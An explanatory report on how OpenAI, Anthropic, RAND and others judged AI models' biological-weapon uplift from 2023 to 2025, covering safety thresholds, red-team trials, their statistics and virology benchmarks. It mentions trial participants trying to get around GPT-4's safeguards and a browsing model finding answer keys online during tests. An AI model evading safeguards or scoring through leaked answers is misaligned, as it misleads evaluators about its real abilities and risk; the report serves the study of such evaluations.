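# How AI developers changed their judgment of biological uplift, 2023 to 2025

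## What biological uplift means and what developers promised to do about it

Since 2023, the companies that build large language models have been testing whether the models could help someone make a biological weapon. In January 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) that its model GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", too small to be conclusive. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks by itself, and treated it as "High capability" in biology, a label that triggers heightened safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), its report on the model's testing, that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a beginner cause severe biological harm.

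Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had taken much the same step in May. The meaning of "uplift" and what each company had promised to do about it determine whether the two companies had changed their minds about the models or had begun to ask a different question about them.

### A difference from a baseline

Biological uplift is the increase in a person's ability to make or use a biological weapon when they have a given AI model, compared with not having it. A model may answer a dangerous question correctly and still provide no uplift if the person could have found the answer with a search engine. When OpenAI introduced its 2024 study, it said that testers had already got GPT-4 and similar models to give out information relevant to biological threats, but that it was unclear whether this improved on other resources. The only earlier comparison that OpenAI cited came from Mouton and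 colleagues at RAND, an American policy research institute.

The baseline is what the person has without the model. An uplift trial directly compares one group that attempts a task with only the baseline and another that also has the model, with graders scoring both. In OpenAI's trial, the baseline was the internet, including databases and articles, and what the participants already knew.

Developers can report uplift as a difference or as a ratio, and the choice affects how large it looks. Suppose 1 novice in 1,000 would succeed with the internet alone and 5 in 1,000 would succeed with a model. That is an increase of 0.4 percentage points, but also a fivefold increase. OpenAI gave its 2024 results as differences in points on a ten-point scale, while Anthropic in 2025 divided one group's average score by the other's. Both companies were grading written answers, so neither figure measures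 anyone's chance of building a weapon.

The same model can show more or less uplift depending on the baseline. A new model often looks like a small step when compared with its immediate predecessor, but these steps add up when models are compared with the resources of a fixed year. OpenAI acknowledged in July 2025 that each recent gain "may appear minor" alone, but believed that such gains could together carry a model across the company's threshold. Anthropic chose 2023 as its fixed year, and explained in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that it wanted to know how much risk the current generations of models were creating. It also conceded that the comparison is hard to make in practice. Researchers running a later trial cannot give participants the internet as it stood in 2023, so the control group only approximates that baseline.

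Uplift also depends on who is using the assistant. A novice, meaning someone with basic technical training such as an undergraduate science degree but no specialist experience, can gain a lot from a knowledgeable assistant but will struggle to notice when it is wrong. An expert needs less help but can make better use of it. In 2024, OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students to see how the effect varied with expertise. The outside specialists who tried ChatGPT agent in 2025 thought it would particularly benefit graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience.

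Both developers nonetheless defined their main biological thresholds in terms of help to novices, because far more people hold a science degree than know how to handle a dangerous virus. Anthropic wrote that help at this level "could greatly increase the number of actors" capable of such damage, and that there was no clear reason to expect defences to improve at the same pace.

### Known threats and new ones, plans and laboratories

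A model might widen access to threats that specialists already understand, or it might help someone devise a new one. OpenAI's 2024 study tested only access, because OpenAI considered the core strength of language models to be synthesizing existing text. The distinction persisted in later announcements. In June 2025, OpenAI executives forecast that some successors of its o3 model would reach the High level. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) explained that the company was worried about "novice uplift" and was not necessarily predicting new types of weapon.

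OpenAI cautioned in 2024 that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat, and that its study had not tested whether anyone could physically build one. Laboratory work depends partly on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people seldom write down. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic gives the example of the visual cues a practised worker uses to judge the timing of a reaction. An attacker would also need materials, and the persistence to continue after setbacks.

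The larger trials that the two companies published in these years graded written work. Anthropic's graders counted critical failures, mistakes serious enough to make a plan fail in practice, but the trials did not test whether participants could carry out the plans. Anthropic did run a laboratory pilot in 2024, with eight participants and fairly basic tasks.

### How the two policies work

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023 and had revised it three times by 14 May 2025, when the version that governed Claude Opus 4 took effect. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is dated 15 April 2025. Under both policies, the company defines in advance a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its ordinary safeguards would no longer be enough. It tests its stronger models against that threshold and must apply heightened safeguards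 if a model reaches it.

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It released every model before Claude Opus 4 under ASL-2, the ordinary set. ASL-3 is the heightened set and has two standards, one to prevent misuse by customers and another to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Both standards apply when a model reaches CBRN-3, the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

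Anthropic carries out a full assessment when either a model shows a gain on relevant tests equal to a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms, or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting have accumulated. Staff must then map the most likely routes to harm and test a version of the model without its usual refusals, allowing for the tools a realistic attacker would have. They also forecast how much better the model might do before the next assessment. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision.

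They have to decide whether the model falls far enough below the threshold, and the burden of proof is on showing that it does. If Anthropic cannot show this, it has promised to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It said in a footnote that there could be "a substantial period" in which models were not demonstrably close to the threshold but the company still could not rule out the risk to its own satisfaction. So this policy can require the heightened safeguards even if no one has found that a model is dangerous.

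OpenAI runs a set of automated tests on each covered model. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set beforehand that suggests the model may have reached the level of concern. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the scores along with all other available evidence. It can conclude that the model has crossed the capability threshold, that it has not, or that the question needs a "deep dive", such as expert probing or a laboratory study. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

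The Framework has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model with High capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model has Critical capability if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could, with the right equipment, make a biological threat without human intervention. At that level, OpenAI has promised to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI still used both levels in its later system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for life-sciences research. Anthropic's higher threshold, CBRN-4, concerns substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

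The Framework's section on threshold decisions has no equivalent of Anthropic's written default for inconclusive tests. OpenAI's precaution in July 2025 therefore looks like a judgment that its policy allowed but did not require.

### The two thresholds, phrase by phrase

The detailed definition at the end of the RSP describes CBRN-3 as the ability to "significantly assist" people "with basic STEM backgrounds" in "obtaining, producing, or deploying CBRN weapons". OpenAI's Framework sets High capability at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". The better-known phrase "meaningfully help a novice" is OpenAI's paraphrase of this rule in the ChatGPT agent card.

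The policies do not define "significantly" or "meaningful" with a number. Anthropic wrote that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold, and that it kept a list of particular capabilities of concern, which it treats as sensitive. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether a given result crosses the threshold. OpenAI's word "counterfactual" means that it counts only help the person could not have had otherwise, and Anthropic does the same by naming a comparison. But OpenAI also requires that the help *enable* the novice to create the threat. Significant assistance that still left the novice unable to do so would seem to meet Anthropic's wording but not OpenAI's.

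The two companies describe nearly the same person. OpenAI's novice is "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", and Anthropic elsewhere in its policy gives an undergraduate degree as the example. Anthropic adds that this person has funding and up to a year to spend, while OpenAI's definition sets no time limit.

The thresholds differ more in what the model helps people do, and Anthropic has two versions of this wording. The summary table in the RSP refers to helping people "create/obtain and deploy" such weapons, while the appendix uses "or" instead of "and". On a strict reading, a model that helped only with production would cross the appendix's threshold but not the table's. Anthropic used both versions in May 2025, the table's in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and the appendix's in a footnote to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). OpenAI's threshold mentions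 only creation and covers only known biological and chemical threats.

The baselines also differ. Anthropic compares full access to the model with "2023-level online resources", while OpenAI compares it with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. GPT-4 was available in 2023, but Anthropic's policy doesn't specify whether a chatbot counts as an online resource. If it does, the same model would show less uplift against Anthropic's baseline than against OpenAI's.

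### Ruling out and ruling in

Much of the odd phrasing of 2025, when companies acted on a danger they had not found, comes from the kind of test they were running. Suppose a swimming club has to judge which of its members could swim the English Channel, and it asks each of them to swim two kilometres in a heated pool. This is a rule-out evaluation, because a member who gives up after ten lengths could not cross the Channel, but one who finishes may or may not be able to. To find out, the club would need a rule-in evaluation, perhaps six hours in cold open water, which requires a boat and a crew. Once every member can finish the pool swim, it no longer helps the club judge who could cross. The club can then pay for the harder test or send a safety boat out with everyone it cannot exclude.

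Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out evaluations. Rule-in evaluations are scarcer because they typically require trials with people. Some tests serve both purposes, with a separate cutoff score for each. On one long virology task, Anthropic took a score below 50% as ruling out the ASL-3 threshold and a score above 80% as ruling it in, while scores in between called for more evidence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7%, according to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, and the company kept the model at ASL-2 based on its overall results.

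This makes OpenAI's two statements easier to reconcile. The first was based on a trial designed to detect uplift, and the differences it found were not statistically significant. OpenAI noted that a trial with 100 participants could detect only very large effects, so the result did not rule out uplift either. By July 2025, the company was asking whether it could safely assume that a model was below the threshold. Both statements could be true of a single model, but they were about different models, and people still dispute how much of the change came from the models and how much from how developers judged them.

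### The judgments in order

| Date | Developer or institute, and model | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI, GPT-4 | Testers could draw out information relevant to biological threats |
| January 2024 | RAND, language models of 2023 | No statistically significant difference between plans made with a model and with the internet alone |
| January 2024 | OpenAI, GPT-4 | "At most a mild uplift", not conclusive |
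| 2024, published 2025 | Anthropic, a version of Claude | No evidence of uplift in the small laboratory pilot |
| February 2025 | Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | ASL-2 is enough; "substantial probability" that the next model may need ASL-3 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, all its models so far | Not yet capable enough to pose severe biological risks, even without safeguards |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 as a precaution; the need for it neither established nor excluded |
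| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4 | Below the threshold; ASL-2 |
| June 2025 | OpenAI, speaking to Axios, successors of o3 | Some will probably reach High |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | High as a precaution, without "definitive evidence" |
| August 2025 | OpenAI, the reasoning model in GPT-5 | High again, also without "definitive evidence" |

People draw four different conclusions from this record. Some conclude from the trials of 2023 and 2024 that language models add little to what the internet already offers. Anthropic and OpenAI concluded in 2025 that they could no longer rule out serious uplift and should act before it was proven. Some critics reply that high scores and better written plans have not shown danger, because what counts is success in a laboratory. Others think the change came too late, because models already available to the public could give real help to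 someone trying to build a weapon.

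## 2023 and 2024: the case that models added little to the internet

The view that language models added little rests on the fact that making and using a biological weapon takes information, materials, a laboratory, practical skill and a means of release, and the attempt fails if any of these is missing. Better information therefore helps only someone who has everything else. If the information was already online and almost nobody managed to use it, something else must have been stopping them.

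OpenAI made a similar argument based on its own trial. Its researchers were surprised that a quick search could turn up dangerous information, including detailed methods and troubleshooting advice. Since bioterrorism was still rare, OpenAI concluded that laboratory access and expertise in fields such as microbiology were "more likely to be the bottleneck".

The record of past attacks seems to support this. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, published by RAND in January 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest cited a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years. Thirty-six of them, about one in 5,800, used a biological weapon. Those 36 killed nine people in all, and the median one killed nobody.

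Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) made the fullest scholarly version of the case in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They described the steps from intention through design, production and testing to release, with information gathering coming early. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and access to materials needed for the later steps. A chatbot that speeds up information gathering may not help with those steps, and they knew of no experiment linking better information to success in them.

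However, attacks may be rare only because few people want to carry one out, so their rarity doesn't show what a motivated group could do with better advice. RAND's own example of a failure is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. In RAND's account, its biological attack failed because the group did not understand the bacterium it was using, so at least part of what it lacked was knowledge. Even when a fact is on the internet, a group may still need an adviser to find and explain it. Researchers could test whether the chatbots of 2023 were better advisers than a search engine.

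### RAND's fifteen teams

RAND ran its study as a red-team exercise, in which people play the attacker. Twelve teams of three researchers each had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan for a biological attack. RAND set four scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company, and gave each scenario to three teams. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had a language model, which RAND called only "LLM A" or "LLM B".

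Eight judges, four with expertise in biology and four in security, scored the plans for feasibility from 1, for a plan with catastrophic flaws, to 9, for a flawless one. They debated their disagreements for two days before giving final scores. RAND then multiplied each plan's biological and operational scores and took the square root to get a single measure of viability. This method penalises uneven scores, so a plan with scores of 5 and 1 gets 2.2, while a plan with two scores of 3 gets 3.

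| Teams | Average viability | Difference from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only (4 teams) | 3.52 | | |
| Internet and LLM A (4 teams) | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and LLM B (4 teams) | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Both models together (8 teams) | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The p-value is the probability of getting a gap at least this large by chance if the model made no difference. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05, and none of these is near it. The teams with LLM A beat the internet-only team in two scenarios and lost to it in two. The judges did not think any of the plans, with or without a model, gave an attacker a sufficient basis for an effective attack.

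The chat logs help explain the result. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to search engines. LLM B answered more readily, but its users had to check its answers, and one team thought this checking might make it "a net neutral". Mouton and colleagues called some outputs "unfortunate" but judged that these generally matched information already online.

An attacker using a public chatbot would get the same refusals, so the test was realistic in that respect. But RAND did not test models without guardrails, so its scores are weak evidence of how much relevant information the models contained.

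RAND added three more teams to one scenario. Two of them had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or of language models. Using a model, they scored 2.12 and 1.25, the third-lowest and lowest of all fifteen plans. The third team knew language models very well but had no background in biology or operations, and it scored 5.24, the highest of all. RAND attributed this to the team's diligent reading of the scientific literature rather than to the model. The score may also be too high, because the plan did not go through the judges' full discussion, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

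RAND concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a model. That seems right, but it leaves open whether a model helps novices, which the developers' thresholds later focused on. The two inexperienced teams, the closest in the study to novices, scored low even with a model, so the model did not make them competent planners. But RAND had no comparable team working with the internet alone, so the scores don't show whether the model helped them.

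The main comparison was also very imprecise. RAND estimated that the study could have detected a change of about 1.0 point, and would have needed ten times the sample to detect a change of 0.22. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data) from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. An improvement of 0.8 on an average of 3.5 would matter to a risk assessment, but a trial of this size would probably have missed it.

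In its summary, RAND nonetheless stated confidently that planning such an attack was beyond the "capability frontier" of the models of summer 2023. RAND was more careful in the body of the report. It had not measured how far beyond the frontier the task was, and it wrote that its results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

### OpenAI's hundred participants

OpenAI published its GPT-4 trial the same month, with more people and much smaller tasks. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group used only the internet, and the other half also used GPT-4. Each person worked alone in a supervised session of up to five hours.

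Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote five tasks, one for each stage OpenAI distinguished: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Gryphon based each task on a different agent and process so that nobody could combine the answers into one working plan. A virologist with more than ten years' experience assessing biological threats graded the answers without knowing who had used the model. A second expert confirmed the grades, and OpenAI also checked them with an automated grader.

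On a ten-point scale of accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than experts without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. The gains in completeness were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. OpenAI cautioned that the completeness scores might partly reflect how much people write down, since language models produce long answers and someone using a search engine may not record every detail. It found no trend in the originality of the answers, no saving of time, and no difference in how hard participants thought the tasks were.

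The experts used a helpful-only version of GPT-4, which had its refusals removed, while the students used the standard version. OpenAI observed that people with the standard version spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its safety mechanisms. A rough automated count found a refusal or technical error in about 10% of student conversations, compared with 1% for the experts. The students' gain of 0.25 is therefore a result for GPT-4 with its safeguards on. No inexperienced participant used the unrestricted model, although that combination is the most relevant to a threshold defined by help to novices.

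The students were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25, and OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing them with the experts. A commenter on the LessWrong post *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on…* noticed that experts with only the internet had not done notably better than students. The trial cannot distinguish between two interpretations of this result. If a doctorate gives little advantage on these tasks, they may have measured skill at searching the web more than skill in biology. Another commenter found the result mildly reassuring, because it would mean that expert knowledge does not help much and that a model supplying it would not help much either.

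OpenAI thought its result differed from RAND's, though people often cite the two as having found the same thing. It wrote that unrestricted GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats", and suggested several reasons why RAND had found nothing similar, including RAND's use of teams, longer tasks and different scoring.

### What a trial of this size can detect

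How much weight to put on "not significant" depends on how large an effect the trial could have found. Suppose that 25 people use the model and 25 do not, as in each of OpenAI's cohorts. The researchers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, on a one-sided test that looks only for improvement, and they want an 80% chance of noticing a real effect (the "power" of the test). The smallest effect they can reliably detect is then

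(1.645 + 0.842) × √(2/25) ≈ 0.70 standard deviations.

The figure 1.645 corresponds to the 5% limit and 0.842 to the 80% target. A standard deviation measures how widely individual scores are spread. If scores on a task had a standard deviation of 2 points, the model would have to raise the average by about 1.4 points for the researchers to have a good chance of noticing.

OpenAI's Bonferroni correction made the test stricter. A researcher who runs 25 independent tests of a useless model, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 72% chance of getting at least one. The correction reduces that risk by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. As an illustration, 25 comparisons (five measures at each of five stages) would lower the limit for a single test to 0.2%, raise the figure of 1.645 to 2.878, and raise the smallest detectable effect to about 1.05 standard deviations, or 2.1 points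 in the example.

On the same assumption, the experts' gain of 0.88 points is 0.44 of a standard deviation. If GPT-4 helped experts by that amount on a task, a corrected test with 25 people in each group would fail to detect it about nine times out of ten. An uncorrected test would fail to detect it slightly more than half the time.

In a footnote, OpenAI added that the difference "would be statistically significant" if it had tested only total accuracy, and so had no need to correct for multiple comparisons. It did not say which cohort it meant, but it probably meant the experts, whose gain was much larger. Besides removing the need for a correction, combining five tasks evens out some of the luck in each one. If a participant's five scores were unrelated, a standard deviation of 2 points on each task would shrink to about 0.9 for the average, and a gain of 0.88 would be nearly a full standard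 deviation. The real benefit is smaller, because people who do well on one task tend to do well on the others.

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, thought this footnote should have been the headline. He argued that the Bonferroni correction is for researchers who test many hypotheses in the hope that one will work, whereas OpenAI had one obvious question from the start, which was whether the model makes people more accurate. In his view, OpenAI had underreported the risk, probably inadvertently, by correcting for all the other comparisons.

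Marcus seems to be right on that central point, but some of his other evidence is less persuasive. He noted that on each of the five tasks, more experts with GPT-4 than without it scored at least 8 out of 10, and he compared this to tossing five coins and getting five tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did every task, so the five results are not independent. If the stronger biologists were placed in the GPT-4 group by chance, that group would tend to do better on every task.

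Marcus also pointed out that four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score on the formulation task, against one of the 25 without it. The difference is fourfold, but if five people were going to reach the score with or without GPT-4, a random split would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. Marcus called for a larger group of experts and a single preregistered test, which would provide better evidence than any reanalysis.

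A non-significant result can mean that there is no effect, or that the trial was too small or too noisy to show one. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that neither study was conclusive, because the same differences might have been significant with many more participants. He also objected that OpenAI's graders gave no credit for later steps in a category if a participant had missed an earlier one, so someone who made one early mistake could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. The rule reflects the fact that an early mistake would stop a real attempt, but it also lets a single error change a score a lot, which makes a modest improvement harder to detect.

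Walsh also objected that OpenAI had used only one threat scenario, but OpenAI described five tasks on different agents. His broader concern about generalising from a few scenarios and models still applies, especially to RAND, which did not name the models it tested.

OpenAI had already conceded much of this. It wrote that standard statistical methods mostly protect against false positives, while "false negatives are potentially much more costly" when testing a model for danger. A false positive here means unnecessary safeguards or more testing, and a false negative means releasing a dangerous model in the belief that it is harmless. A researcher who takes this difference seriously would accept more false positives than usual, but the Bonferroni correction allows fewer.

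Even a significant result would not have settled how much uplift is too much. OpenAI used a score of 8 out of 10 as its threshold for increased concern but admitted that it did not know what level of access to information would be dangerous. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) still lists the lack of well-defined criteria among the weaknesses shared by the RAND and OpenAI studies, and proposes that researchers set criteria such as participants' qualifications and the required success rate in advance.

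### Meta's trial and the reviews of 2024

Meta ran a similar trial before releasing its Llama 3 models in July 2024, and described it in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Teams of two had six hours to plan a fictitious biological or chemical attack. Some teams had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience. The control teams used the internet, and the rest also had Llama 3, which could search the web, run code and consult several hundred relevant scientific papers. In OpenAI's trial, GPT-4 had no tools.

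Specialists scored each plan at four stages, and Meta pooled the scores. It found no significant uplift overall, for either of the two model sizes it tested, or for biological or chemical scenarios separately. It concluded that releasing the models was unlikely to increase the danger from such attacks.

Meta's result is useful because its less-skilled teams were closer to novices than OpenAI's students, and because it compared like with like. But it is hard to assess. Meta wrote that a preliminary study and a power analysis had shown its sample to be large enough, but it didn't publish the size of effect it had set out to detect. It also didn't publish the number of teams or their scores, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval as they can for RAND's result.

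By the end of 2024, the published trials suggested that language models added little to what people could find on the internet, and official opinion in the United States agreed. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, had concluded in January that language models did not significantly increase the risk because they offered nothing new beyond the internet. Peppin and colleagues quoted this with approval in December. Their review covered four studies, not including Meta's, and criticised an early and much-discussed one by Soice and colleagues for not checking what participants could have found with a search engine. In that 2023 exercise, small groups of students without scientific training had used chatbots to explore how to cause a pandemic, and the organisers concluded that language models would make dangerous agents widely accessible.

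This was a fair criticism, and so was the larger point that governments were making policy on risks for which there was little public evidence. But Peppin and colleagues also wrote that every study with an internet comparison had found "a non-significant increase in risk", which their own table does not fully support. RAND's average had gone down, and Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3 without giving enough detail to tell whether it was significant. The studies were also not entirely independent, since Gryphon Scientific had taken part in all three that used an internet baseline.

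Walsh saw a problem that better statistics would not fix. A company that tests its own model has an apparent conflict of interest, but an outside institute may not be able to get the unrestricted version needed for an informative test.

### The warnings of 2023

The developers had been less reassuring before these trials. In March 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reported that testers had put the same questions about weapons to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 sometimes shortened the research by several hours without loss of accuracy, and OpenAI thought it was most likely to help people without formal scientific training. But its answers were often too vague to use or contained errors that could derail an attempt, and longer answers were more often wrong.

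Ten months later, OpenAI's trial showed no time savings, and larger gains for experts than for students. These results contradict the 2023 testing less than they appear to, because each task in the trial took only 20 to 30 minutes, which left no room to save several hours, and the experts had the unrestricted model. The trial was still the stronger evidence, because the 2023 testers had chosen their own questions and OpenAI had not randomly assigned them to one tool or the other.

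Outside specialists were mostly unalarmed at the time. In *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do…* (Gaulkin, 2023), Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations recalled spending about ten hours with the model, mostly a version without safety training, and said, "I didn't think it was that scary." Kahn's subject, however, was international conflict, not biology. John Burden, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge, doubted that research was the biggest obstacle to making weapons of mass destruction. He was more worried about what might happen if someone got hold of a model without safeguards and trained it further.

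Anthropic gave a more worrying assessment in July 2023 in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, which describes six months of work in which biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours probing its model through an interface without the usual monitoring. They found that it could produce detailed, accurate, expert-level knowledge, rarely in most areas but often in some, and that larger models did better. Anthropic believed that a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker's work and enable some tasks that the internet alone did not. It called both effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and expected serious risk within two to three years.

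Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had presented the same findings to the US Senate the day before. He wrote in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023) that some steps in causing biological harm depend on knowledge that "cannot be found on Google or in textbooks". Models at the time could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". He saw a substantial risk that, if the trend continued for two to three years without appropriate safeguards, models would be able to fill in all of them.

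This claim is central to the disagreement because the bottleneck argument assumes that the useful information is already online. RAND found nothing in its chat logs that gave the teams with a model a meaningful advantage. But those teams had to deal with refusals, and not all of their members were bioterrorism specialists, so some may not have known which missing steps to ask about. Anthropic's testers were biosecurity experts with fuller access. However, Anthropic had no control group and kept its detailed findings secret, so outsiders could not verify that the knowledge was both important and hard to find. It acknowledged that an important experiment would be to measure how much faster people worked with a model than with a search engine.

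RAND and Anthropic were also making claims about models from different years. RAND assessed the models of summer 2023, and Mouton and colleagues left open whether the task was "just beyond" those models or would always be out of reach. Amodei agreed that those models were unreliable. His forecast was about their successors, and the period it gave ran from July 2025 to July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave novices some uplift in a small controlled study in early 2025, though even the best plan written with its help contained mistakes that would have made the plan fail. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to its next major model in May 2025, 22 months after Amodei's testimony.

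## Tests of biological knowledge on which models passed experts

After the trials of early 2024, much of the new evidence came from written tests that models answered without a human user. These tests are easier to run than uplift trials, because a developer can put the same few hundred questions to every version of a model, while a trial requires recruiting and supervising dozens of people. The tests can't measure uplift directly, but if a model correctly answers practical questions that specialists with a search engine get wrong, it is harder to argue that the model adds nothing to what people can already find on the internet.

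### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary co-written by the centre's director, 57 virologists helped develop the test's 322 questions, many of which include an image. Most of the test is about troubleshooting, or working out why an experiment has gone wrong. The virologists based many questions on niche problems from their own work and tried to write questions that nobody could answer with a quick search. SecureBio concentrated on methods with both peaceful and harmful uses and left out overtly hazardous material.

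Each virologist in the comparison group was given only questions from their own sub-field, and none they had written or reviewed. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use anything except colleagues and language models. The virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of them on the questions in their own specialities, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52*.

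AI Frontiers reported that older models had also outscored most of the experts: GPT-4o did better than 53% of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro better than 67%, and o1 better than 89%. GPT-4o was released in 2024, so a public model had apparently matched the median expert months before anyone published the comparison.

An average of 22.1% seems very low for specialists answering questions in their own fields. Part of the reason is that other people's niche problems are hard, but the scoring also matters. Each question lists between 4 and 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out every true statement and no false one. Suppose a question has seven statements, and someone judges each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct answer is

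0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21.

Under the "multiple select" rule, a test-taker must judge every statement in a question correctly to get credit. Guessing is therefore nearly useless, since tossing a coin for each of seven statements would succeed 1 time in 128. If each question has seven statements, and the chance of judging each one correctly is the same and independent of the others, experts who average 22% may be getting about four statements in five right. On the same assumptions, o3's score corresponds to judging 89% of the statements correctly. Its score is twice the experts', but the gap in accuracy on single statements is only about eight percentage points.

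OpenAI tested its models on 350 virology questions from SecureBio in a more lenient format, in which the model had to choose a single answer. The human average was 40%. OpenAI's *deep research system card*, published in February 2025, covers a tool that searches the web and writes reports. The released version scored 55%, a version without the final safety training scored 62%, and GPT-4o scored about 41%. In July, ChatGPT agent did no better on these questions than earlier models. Every model beat the human average, but the margin ranged from about 1 point to 22.

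AI Frontiers argues that a VCT score is a reasonable proxy for useful virological ability, which an attacker could exploit as easily as a legitimate researcher. That seems fair if the ability in question is giving advice. But the test questions list possible explanations, which someone with a failed experiment would first have to think of. A virologist at work can also run another experiment or ask a colleague, which the test rules didn't allow.

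People using a model may also score lower than the model does alone. Zhang and colleagues gave VCT questions to ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy. They averaged 5.1% with only the ordinary internet and 27.7% when they could also use several leading models of 2025. The models took people with no scientific training past the experts' average, but o3, one of those models, had scored 43.8% by itself.

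### Laboratory protocols

LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, is a multiple-choice test of skills used in biology research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 gives results for four parts of it. Opus 4 matched or beat the human baseline on three: understanding protocols, manipulating DNA sequences and planning molecular cloning. It scored well below the baseline on the fourth, interpreting figures from papers. Anthropic had set its threshold at human level on all four parts, so Opus 4 did not reach it. But the model had no search or bioinformatics tools, and an attacker would have both.

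How models compare with experts can depend on the format of the questions, as results on ProtocolQA, the protocol part of LAB-Bench, show. On the multiple-choice version, AI Frontiers gives o3 78% and the human experts 79%. OpenAI made 108 of these questions open-ended. Each describes a published protocol with a serious error added and the result of following it, and the model has to explain how to fix the procedure. OpenAI also gave the questions to 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. Their median score was 42%, and their "consensus" score, presumably for the answers they gave as a group, was 54%. Deep research scored 28%. ChatGPT agent did better than any earlier model, but OpenAI reported in July that all the models still scored below the median expert.

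Experts also did much worse without answer options, scoring 42% compared with 79%, although these were different groups of people. The models' drop therefore doesn't by itself show that they had only been good at recognising the right option. In April, OpenAI had reported 43% for o3 on the open-ended version, one point above the median expert, which made o3 look about level with experts in both formats. OpenAI later lowered that figure after "further decontamination efforts" to correct for leaked answers.

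A score below the expert median is also less reassuring than it sounds, because at least half of the 19 scientists scored at or below the median too.

Reported results can differ even on the same test. BioLP-bench has 800 questions about 11 laboratory protocols, and experts average about 38%. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that o3-mini and all its later models had scored higher than the experts. Two months later, AI Frontiers reported a score of 34% for the newer o4-mini, slightly below the expert average. Differences in prompting or grading may explain the discrepancy, and a gap of a few points on such a test is weak evidence that a model is better or worse than experts.

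### Answers that leak onto the internet

Contamination means that a model scores well because it has come across the answers. Developers have long tried to prevent this by keeping test questions out of training data. OpenAI explained in the deep research card that this was no longer enough, because a model that browses the web can find a published answer key, or a discussion containing hints, during the test. In a test of hacking, deep research's success rate on professional-level challenges fell from 29.6% to 17.7% once OpenAI removed the attempts in which the model had found hints or solutions online.

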